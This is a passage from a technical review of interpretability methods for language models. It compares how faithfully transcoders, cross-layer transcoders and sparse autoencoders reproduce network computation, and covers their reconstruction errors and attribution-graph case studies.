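The original and replacement Jacobians agree poorly in the language models where researchers have compared them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the MLP and its transcoder. The transcoder features that are near copies of neurons gave the same similarity on their own, while the remaining features gave about 0.05.

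Some of this shortfall is unavoidable. Each active feature adds one term to the sum above, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond in many more. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested a simple alternative, the layer's own neurons, keeping as many of them as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came close to the best possible score for that number of directions. The limit on active features accounts for much of the gap between 0.3 and 1, but it doesn't explain why the transcoders scored lower than the neurons.

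Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, made a similar comparison in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. The Jacobian match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew, although larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error. Their proposed alternative replaces features with units that each apply a small linear map to the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

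Here $\phi$ is the activation function that switches unit $t$ on or off. Because $U_tV_t$ is a matrix, one active unit can respond in many directions. At the same L0, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and the match was more stable as the mixtures grew. However, it was harder to work out what each unit does, and the attribution graphs are more unwieldy.

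The testbed in *Sparse Transformer*, where the true vectors are known, also shows that a low error does not guarantee that a transcoder has recovered those vectors. Its transcoder reached a normalized error of 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with many dimensions, but a much weaker match than one would expect from the reconstruction error.

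### A two-step calculation that becomes one step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in a further way, by skipping a step that the network performs. Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network to demonstrate this. It takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and calculates

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

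XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers, no attention, and hand-set weights. The table shows the case $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, where both XORs are true.

| Layer | Neuron | Value on this input |
|---|---|---|
| First | $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ | 1 |
| First | $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ | 0 |
| First | $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ | 0 |
| First | $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$ | 1 |
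| Second | $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$ | 1 |

The second layer needs the first layer's results. If only one XOR were true, $e+f+g+h$ would be 1 and $i$ would be 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT kept the two steps. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the answer was true. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and four detected cases in which one of the XORs is false. These eight features wrote the outputs of both layers directly.

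A single feature can do this. On the input in the table, $a - b - c + d$ equals 4, and on the other 15 inputs it is at most 2, so a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 3 is active only on this input. It can write $e=1$ and $h=1$ to the first layer's output and $i=1$ to the second's. An attribution graph would show the inputs connected directly to the answer, with no error nodes, and would not show that the second layer had used $e$ and $h$.

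An intervention might not reveal the mistake. If researchers subtracted this feature's contribution in the original network, $e$ and $h$ would fall to 0, then $i$ would fall to 0, and the answer would disappear as the graph predicts. To expose the missing step, they would have to set only $e$ to 0. The network's answer would then change from 1 to 0, but the CLT's lookup feature would still give 1. The CLT has no separate feature for $e$, so researchers wouldn't get the idea for this experiment from the graph.

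CLTs are meant to merge some work across layers, as in the Copenhagen example, so researchers have to distinguish harmless merging from skipped steps. Lange and colleagues propose blocking what a later layer reads from an earlier one. The behaviour should survive if the two layers independently build up the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms what the earlier one computed. The direction in which each layer writes can also help distinguish these cases. In the toy network, $e$ to $h$ and $i$ occupy separate directions in the residual stream, so the second layer can't simply be amplifying the first layer's output.

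### Why the training loss favours the shortcut

The CLT's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but does not measure whether the CLT keeps the network's intermediate steps. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, and adds nothing if the penalty counts only the number of active features.

The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues also depends on the size of the decoder vectors, but it joins all of a feature's vectors into one long vector before measuring its length. For a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, joining the vectors gives

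$$\|(d_1,d_2,d_3,d_4)\| = \sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2$$

while measuring them separately would give

$$\|d_1\|+\|d_2\|+\|d_3\|+\|d_4\| = 4$$

In general, the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. The tanh reduces the shortcut's penalty further because it levels off near 1. The table assumes activations of 1 and a coefficient $c$ of 1 inside the tanh.

| How the CLT writes to the layers | Length inside tanh | Penalty |
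|---|---|---|
| One feature writes to one layer | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature writes to four layers, vectors joined | 2 | 0.96 |
| One feature writes to four layers, lengths added | 4 | 1.00 |
| Four features each write to one layer | 1 each | 3.05 |

Extending an existing feature to three more layers adds 0.20 to the penalty, while using three new features adds 2.28. So the CLT will tend to extend an early feature whenever that feature can predict the later layers' outputs well enough.

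### Signs of the shortcut in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a large language model well enough to check this directly, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their theory.

The first prediction was that CLTs would use more features in early layers. To test it, the researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The PLTs had a similar number in every layer, even though the researchers had also trained their layers together. This makes it unlikely that the early layers simply contain more to describe.

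In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all 36 layers, so the number used can vary by layer. Most were in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, with a peak of 14.4 per token in layer 16. But layer 3 used 13.8, even though it is easy to reconstruct. The last layers used few of their own features, partly because features from earlier layers helped reconstruct them. Zhuo and colleagues consider the high early figures consistent with Lange and colleagues' account. However, the imbalance is much smaller than in GPT-2, and their JumpReLU CLT also used the most features in layer 16.

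This flexible CLT had an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for a CLT that used ten features in every layer. But a higher score doesn't show that the extra early features are faithful, because a lookup feature in the first layer would also score well.

The second prediction was that CLT graphs would attribute the output mainly to early layers. For Gemma-2-2B, Lange and colleagues calculated the share of positive influence on the top token that came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

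$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. With PLTs, the share rose roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The researchers say they ran 60 prompts, split equally among memorised passages, prompts they wrote and sentences from the internet, but their chart's caption gives 45.

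The two dictionaries in this test came from different teams, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The measure also assigns all of a CLT feature's influence to the layer where the feature reads, even if it writes mostly to much later layers. So even a CLT that had correctly merged repeated work across layers would show more influence from early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer different evidence from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But if several layers compute a feature together, it may not resemble a single neuron in any of them, so this result also fits both readings.

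Together, these findings make it likely that CLTs shift computation to earlier layers, but they don't establish how much of that shift hides real intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues call their evidence from language models suggestive but not definitive.

### How much layer-by-layer training helps

Defenders of transcoders can reply that training leaves little room for a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues hope to limit the problem by training on varied text and by requiring the CLT to reproduce the output of every layer, not just the final answer. Olah returns to the sorting analogy to argue that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program.

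Drori relied on this argument in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* when designing a replacement model for Pythia-70M in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Drori worried that a model built only from its own earlier features might find a completely different way to reproduce the activations. Drori therefore included a second training mode, in which every dictionary reads the network's original activations and has only one hidden layer, and expected this to prevent major departures from the original circuits.

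Matching outputs are better evidence of a matching mechanism for PLTs than for CLTs. A PLT must produce each layer's output from that layer's own input, so it can't skip a layer, although Olah's example shows it can still use the wrong mechanism within one. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but it can produce a later layer's output from features in earlier layers. In the Boolean network, the CLT matched both layers perfectly and still skipped the second step.

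A better reply is that the Boolean network is too small to be representative. It has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table needs just four features for the true cases. With ten XOR pairs that must all be true, the network would need 21 neurons in two layers, while a lookup table would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ entries for the true cases. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems. However, a CLT with millions of features has room for many entries, and it only needs them for patterns that are common in its training data.

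### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

One reader of the Boolean experiment questioned its standard of faithfulness, arguing that faithfulness is about whether the replacement model still matches the network on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. Suppose the lookup feature described above writes 1 when $a-b-c+d$ is 4, and proportionally less for smaller values above its threshold. On the input $(0.8, -0.8, -0.8, 0.8)$, the original network gives $e = h = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$, while the lookup feature gives 0.8 for all three. The two models agree on every training input, but on this one their values for $i$ differ by a factor of four.

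Lange agreed that a faithful model should usually generalise in the same way, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input but use different circuits. Another reader asked whether a CLT with only one layer of features could be faithful here, since a single MLP could compute the whole function. Lange said it could not, because the original circuit has two steps and the purpose of a CLT is to show how the network solved the task.

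The first reader didn't want to argue over definitions and cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting a model's answers, but it is too weak for finding out whether a model carried out the intermediate calculations in a maths problem or recalled the answer, which is one of the uses Lange and colleagues have in mind.

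The disagreement narrows if predictions also cover the effects of changes inside the network. The two multiplication methods give the same answer on every input, but interrupting repeated addition halfway would have a different effect from interrupting the school method. An explanation with the wrong steps will therefore make some wrong predictions, but researchers may have to change the network's internal activations to find those errors.

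### Proposed repairs

Lange and colleagues consider changing the sparsity penalty the most promising fix to try first. The new penalty would add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. For a feature that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1, the penalty would be 4 instead of 2. They had not trained a CLT this way, but Hansen, who commented on their work, had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3. Hansen saw little difference in how L0 varied between layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside the tanh. Hansen thought a separate penalty on decoder length might help.

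The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the penalty table above, adding the lengths raises the penalty for a feature that writes to four layers only from 0.96 to 1.00, far below the 3.05 for four separate features. A smaller coefficient would make the difference matter more. Alternatively, applying the tanh to each layer's vector separately and then adding the results would give one feature that writes to four layers the same penalty as four separate features. Hansen's experiment measured only the spread of L0, so it doesn't show whether the circuits became more or less faithful.

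This repair would not apply directly to Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, which has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the 360 features with the highest activation multiplied by the norm of their concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be kept.

A more direct approach is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs 3,240 decoder matrices, but a limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400 and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. It would also prevent a feature in an early layer from writing the final answer directly. But it would not have fixed the Boolean network, where the shortcut spans only two layers, and a CLT could still skip steps within each five-layer window. The limit would also split up features that do persist across many layers, making the graphs longer again.

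Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in L0 between layers, though this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. They also propose rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried something related with an ordinary transcoder, starting each feature's encoder close to a neuron's input direction. After training, 92% of features had an encoder similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. This shows that a transcoder can stay closer to the network's own parts without losing accuracy. However, much of the similarity comes from the starting point, so the similarity is not independent evidence of a better mechanism.

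## Is the unexplained error noise or missing computation?

The four views of what justifies trust disagree about the error, which is the activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce. If the error doesn't affect later layers, researchers can learn most of what they need from its average size. If it contains steps that the network relied on, researchers have to examine it on the particular prompt where those steps mattered, even when the average is small. The answer also affects intervention tests, which usually hold the error constant, and claims about mechanism, which would be incomplete if the error contains some of the steps.

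The same activation always produces the same error, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for it. The useful question is whether later layers use the information in the error.

Most of the evidence comes from SAEs, whose errors differ from those of transcoders. An SAE on the residual stream loses part of everything the network has computed so far, while a transcoder loses only part of what one MLP adds to the stream. The same relative error should therefore usually do less damage in a transcoder.

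### Errors compared with random changes

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (March 2024), Gurnee replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. For comparison, Gurnee moved the original activation the same distance in a random direction. Averaged over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random move, depending on the layer.

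SAE reconstructions still did more harm than random changes when Gurnee changed only one token, so errors accumulating across tokens did not cause the gap. The tendency of SAEs to produce vectors that are too short did not cause it either. The gap varied greatly between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random change, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer also tended to have one at other layers.

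With SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because an attention layer adds a single update while the residual stream accumulates the updates from all earlier layers. Transcoders also replace single updates, so this lower range probably applies better to them, although Gurnee did not test any.

### A fairer baseline

A random direction may affect the model too little to be a fair comparison for an SAE's errors. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If later layers respond to only 50 of them, a random change puts on average 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50. A random change confined to 100 dimensions that include those 50 would put about half there, nearly eight times as much. Real activations also vary more in some directions than in others, so an SAE's errors could seem unusually harmful just because they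 lie where activations normally vary.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did not test SAE errors, but they found that GPT-2 reacts more strongly to a move towards another real activation than to a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later identified a flaw in that comparison. Moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which has a large effect by itself. They proposed using the difference between two unrelated activations $h_1$ and $h_2$:

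$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{h_1 - h_2}{\|h_1 - h_2\|}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Real activations and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance gave similar results.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with random directions, but most of it disappeared when they used the new baseline. At layer 6, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did. Agreement varied considerably between layers. They relied mainly on averages, so their result doesn't explain the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee saw on some tokens.

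The new baseline removes the evidence that SAE errors are abnormally harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some of them subtracted. We would therefore expect an error that contained missing features to disturb the model roughly as much as such a difference does.

Lee and Heimersheim's experiments also show that large reconstruction errors can have little effect on a model's output. This is usually the case for the end-to-end SAEs they tested, which aim to preserve the model's final predictions. When they lengthened the error vectors, the output changed little until a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

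### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector directly. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts an SAE's error from the original activation, which divides the error into two parts:

$$e(h) = \underbrace{Bh}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{n(h)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the SAE has a feature only for $h_1$. The error is $(0, h_2)$, which is a linear function of the activation. If the SAE also has a feature for $h_2$ that works perfectly above 1 but stays inactive below it, the second number of the error is 0.5 when $h_2$ is 0.5 and 0 when $h_2$ is 2, which no linear function can match. Missing features should therefore appear largely in the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part can come from the SAE's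 own mistakes or from structure that is not a simple sum of features.

In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, linear prediction accounted for about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72%. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of its variance, often more than 90%. Researchers could use such a function to flag tokens that a dictionary will reconstruct badly, but not to identify what the dictionary missed.

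Larger SAEs mainly reduced the linear part of the error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew at a fixed L0. A better procedure for choosing the feature activations cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If these trends continue, training bigger SAEs won't be enough to remove the error.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. But adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error still affects later layers even though it is harder to describe.

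Some of the linear error probably consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left less error on that text, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. Other structure may fit a sparse dictionary badly, however large the dictionary is. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that features active on a large share of tokens often play a real role in the model. When they removed the directions these features occupy and retrained the SAE, few new dense features formed, which suggests that the original ones reflected the model rather than an accident of SAE training.

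These percentages don't apply to transcoders, which predict the output of a nonlinear layer rather than reproduce their own input. But *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to expect linear error there too, since a transcoder's few active features can't match the many directions in which an MLP responds. The paper proposed skip connections to absorb some of this error, but they did not improve replacement scores in GPT-2, so removing linear error from a transcoder doesn't necessarily produce a better explanation.

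### Hard tokens stay hard

Engels and colleagues also predicted a large SAE's error on each token by multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a single constant. This worked well, although less so when the SAEs differed greatly in size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

A larger dictionary can lower the average error and still leave large errors on some tokens, which matters when explaining a single prompt. Suppose it halves the error everywhere, from 4% to 2% on an easy token and from 40% to 20% on a hard one. The hard token's error is still ten times the easy one's. If this pattern holds across dictionary sizes, researchers could use a small dictionary, which needs less compute, to find the tokens where a large one will have high error.

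Hard tokens could be especially damaging in an attribution graph if transcoders at several layers fail on them together, as Gurnee's SAEs tended to. If errors supply 10% of the input at each of four steps, about 66% of the influence traces back to the prompt ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). If they supply 40%, only about 13% does. Engels and colleagues did not test whether transcoders show this pattern, but the same comparison between dictionary sizes would be easy to run on them.

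### Why the size of an error can mislead

Even on one prompt, the size of the error depends on what researchers measure it against. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the other variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

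For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the usual score understated that error by a factor of about 890. A transcoder's score would have the same problem if one direction dominated the MLP's output.

A small reconstruction error may not mean accurate predictions, so examining a prompt's error has to involve more than measuring its size. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Across prompts, the size of the error had almost no relation to whether predictions from the features got the sign of an effect wrong, with Spearman correlations from −0.11 to −0.01. A measure of how well the features' effects combined to explain the model's behaviour was more strongly correlated with these sign errors, at 0.27 to 0.43.

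Some of the error may be neither noise nor missing computation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that researchers should keep the error in place when they change features, because otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of the change with the damage from poor reconstruction. But in the TopK SAEs that Li studied, part of the error only offsets features that switch on or off abruptly, and that part need not contain any of the network's own computation. The effect was minor in Li's ReLU SAEs, where the shift from features switching on or off was only 4.5% as large as the change in the activation.

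### A grammar circuit that depends on its errors

The most detailed evidence that errors contain computation comes from a grammar task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which Gemma-2-2B should prefer "go" to "goes". It uses the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which builds circuits from SAE features and error nodes.

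The earlier paper found that removing the errors of residual-stream SAEs severely disrupts a model, while removing errors at MLP and attention outputs does less damage. It also found that removing a few features could eliminate performance on the task even with every error left in place, so the errors did not contain a complete second copy of the circuit.

Both studies score a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's performance it preserves:

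$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means performance matches the full model's, and 0 means it is no better than with every node averaged. The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures performance, not whether the steps are right.

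Kutsyk and colleagues found that the average score could be badly misleading. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.833, partly because the score's denominator is close to zero when the full model scores the right and wrong verbs almost equally, which produces extreme values. When they kept only prompts on which the model scored the right verb clearly higher, the average fell to 0.526. Even that average was unrepresentative, because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

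Next, they set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their average values in all but the last two layers, and the score fell to 0.13. Restoring one feature for plural subjects, at layer 18, was not enough to repair the damage, though they had expected it to be. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through a small group of readable features later in the network.

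The researchers suggest cross-layer superposition as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, the model builds some features over several layers, and an SAE at one layer detects a feature only once it is nearly complete, so the unfinished versions end up in the error. They tried to test this by training crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, but many of the crosscoder features never became active.

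The repair has other possible explanations. The errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or an older, redundant mechanism for the same task. A reader of the study also suggested that removing the errors might give later layers unfamiliar inputs, so they fail to compute the plural features. Restoring those features would then help even if the errors contained no information about grammar.

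Kutsyk agreed that this was plausible, but pointed out that inserting the error from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form. This is better evidence than the removal experiment because it shows that the errors differ between prompts in a way that affects the answer. It still doesn't show that the information was spread across layers.

The team had less success reading information directly from the error. Simple classifiers at first seemed to work better on the error than on the full residual stream, but the advantage disappeared when Hua trained them with a more suitable method.

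If the cross-layer hypothesis is right, PLTs should have the same problem, since each one covers a single layer. CLTs might have less of it because one feature can write to several layers. Their higher replacement scores fit this prediction, but skipping intermediate steps would also raise those scores. The problem would probably do less damage in PLTs and CLTs than in residual-stream SAEs, since *Sparse Feature Circuits* found that removing MLP errors had a milder effect than removing residual-stream errors.

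Researchers can also avoid reconstruction error by using the network's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from MLP neurons and tests them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. These circuits need no error nodes, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can be as hard to explain as an error node.

### Removing error nodes from transcoders

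Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Llama-2-7B-chat and, on ten samples, compared the original model's predictions with those of the replacement model, with and without error nodes.

| Replacement model | Mean KL divergence | Standard deviation |
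|---|---|---|
| With error nodes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |
| Without error nodes | 46.96 | 18.32 |

Ten samples are enough to show a difference this large, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the second mean runs from 34 to 60, far from the first mean. The sample is too small, though, to show how often the replacement model would fail on other kinds of prompt. The low figure with error nodes is expected because error nodes make the two models match by construction.

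The high figure is better evidence about these transcoders than about errors in general. A model that gave each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ from the original. If the reported figure is for a single prediction, the uncorrected model did far worse than a uniform guess. Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, no more than the residual stream has dimensions. By contrast, the PLTs that Lindsey and colleagues trained for GPT-2 had a KL divergence of 0.33 without error terms.

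This experiment also can't distinguish missing computation from damage, because removing large errors at every layer would probably break the model whatever the errors contained. A better control would replace each error with one of the same length from the same layer on a different prompt. If the model still gave its original answer, that answer probably didn't depend on what the error contained. If the answer shifted towards that of the other prompt, as it did in the grammar task, the error must have contained information that the model used.

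## Do different replacement models explain the same prompt alike?

Researchers can also check an explanation by building a second one for the same prompt with a different replacement model. If both models have acceptable fidelity but the explanations show different steps leading to the same answer, fidelity alone is not enough to determine how the network computes that answer. At least one explanation is wrong, unless both describe the same steps in different units.

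Some replacement models differ only in how they divide concepts into features. One dictionary might have a single feature for "red" where another has three that together mean red, and a researcher could translate between them. But if the answer depends on a general grammar feature in one graph and the other graph has no such feature, regrouping features won't reconcile them, and the two graphs will predict different results for some experiment on the original network.

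### A memorised licence

The MIT licence, which much open-source software uses, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts the last word with almost 100% probability. Lange and colleagues made PLT and CLT graphs of this prediction to find out whether the model uses its general knowledge of language when it recites memorised text.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "bake". Together they single out "sell". The verb features read directly from the verbs in the list. The "sell" features respond to the "and/or" construction and to software licences, and receive some input directly from tokens specific to this text. On this account, the model uses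 its ordinary grammar, with a correction from memory.

The CLT graph also has a "sell" feature and a feature that is active on exactly the commas in this list. But these features get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in this graph, which represents the model as simply looking the word up.

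The verb features were active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 controls, so they are not specific to the licence, though they are narrower than their label implies. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same kind of steering moved the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

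The verb features are unlikely to be an artefact of the PLTs, since they affect tense even in text that the model can't have memorised. The evidence about the MIT licence is weaker. Multiplying the features by a negative factor pushes against the present tense as well as removing their support for it, so it could change the verb's form even if the model had retrieved "sell" from memory. Setting the features to zero would be more informative, because if the probability of "sell" stayed near 100%, that would show the memorised route is enough on its own.

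Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup here, and the PLTs may have added steps that don't exist. One reader objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed one feature. The reply was that CLTs have a systematic reason to miss such features, because training penalizes an early feature only slightly for writing to later layers. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, where a CLT may have few features of its own. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.90 active features per token in the last layer. Still, the Gemma case is a single example, and the PLTs and the CLT came from different teams.

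### Seven steps or one

The same question applies to the analogy prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, where a CLT collapsed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. For this prompt alone, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length in the graph of 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT. A separate comparison over many prompts also found shorter paths with CLTs.

Their measure weights each path by its strength and counts only paths that start at a token. In the worked example from the section on error terms, half of the token's influence reaches the output in two steps and half in three, so the average is 2.5. Because errors interrupt long paths more often than short ones, the PLT average probably understates how long the chains are.

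There is a good case for merging the chain. Seven nearly identical features make a graph harder to read without adding much information. A long chain can also break if the transcoder misses one of its features, and the researcher then can't trace the chain back to the prompt. If each of the seven features independently had a 5% chance of being missed, the chain would be intact only about 70% of the time ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$).

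The case against merging is that the CLT graph also loses the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other in the PLT graph. Suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers could help show whether the original network works this way. If it does, the Copenhagen features in later layers should weaken. If the CLT is right, the suppression should make little difference, because the features at layer 1 already account for the later Copenhagen activity.

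### Breaking the handoff between layers

Lange and colleagues propose a more general test of whether a CLT has merged repeated work or skipped a real step. Researchers would remove an earlier layer's output from a later layer's input, but leave it in the residual stream for all other components. The behaviour should break only if the later layer depends on that output.

Switching off a neuron in the earlier layer would not distinguish between these possibilities, because it would remove both the neuron's direct contribution to the output and its input to the later layer. The behaviour might break in either case.

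In the Boolean network, where the directions were known, blocking the handoff broke the computation. In a language model, researchers would first have to estimate the direction to remove. They could take it from a PLT's decoder, but the test would then depend on one of the dictionaries being compared.

If each layer in the Copenhagen chain only reads the Copenhagen feature and strengthens it, blocking a handoff between layers will still weaken the later copies, so simple amplification will look like a multi-step circuit. Researchers would also have to check whether the later layer writes more of the same feature or uses it to produce a Denmark feature.

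### Addition as a lookup table or a rotation

Independent evidence bears on the dispute over how language models add numbers. In the graph for "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features that resemble entries in a lookup table. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead studied number representations, and found evidence that models arrange numbers on a helix, where they can add by combining rotations.

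Rotation gives the last digit of a sum if the ten digits are placed around a circle at intervals of 36 degrees. The digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits, each of which would need its own entry in a table.

Lindsey and colleagues cite this case as evidence that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training encourages them to preserve information but not geometry. They also point out that a graph of one prompt, like a record of a single program run, can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A network that used one general rule might therefore appear to use a lookup table.

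However, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and still found several partial methods working together. They consider the two accounts complementary. In their view, many CLT features are more or less precise versions of the same periodic calculation, but some important ones, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

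They also argue that some intermediate step is unavoidable. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one amount from the first number plus another from the second:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. This argument applies to transcoder features and ordinary neurons, but not to the gated neurons in models such as Llama. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so one reading can rule out 1+3 and the other 2+4. In such a model, a transcoder might need lookup features for a step that the model performs by multiplication.

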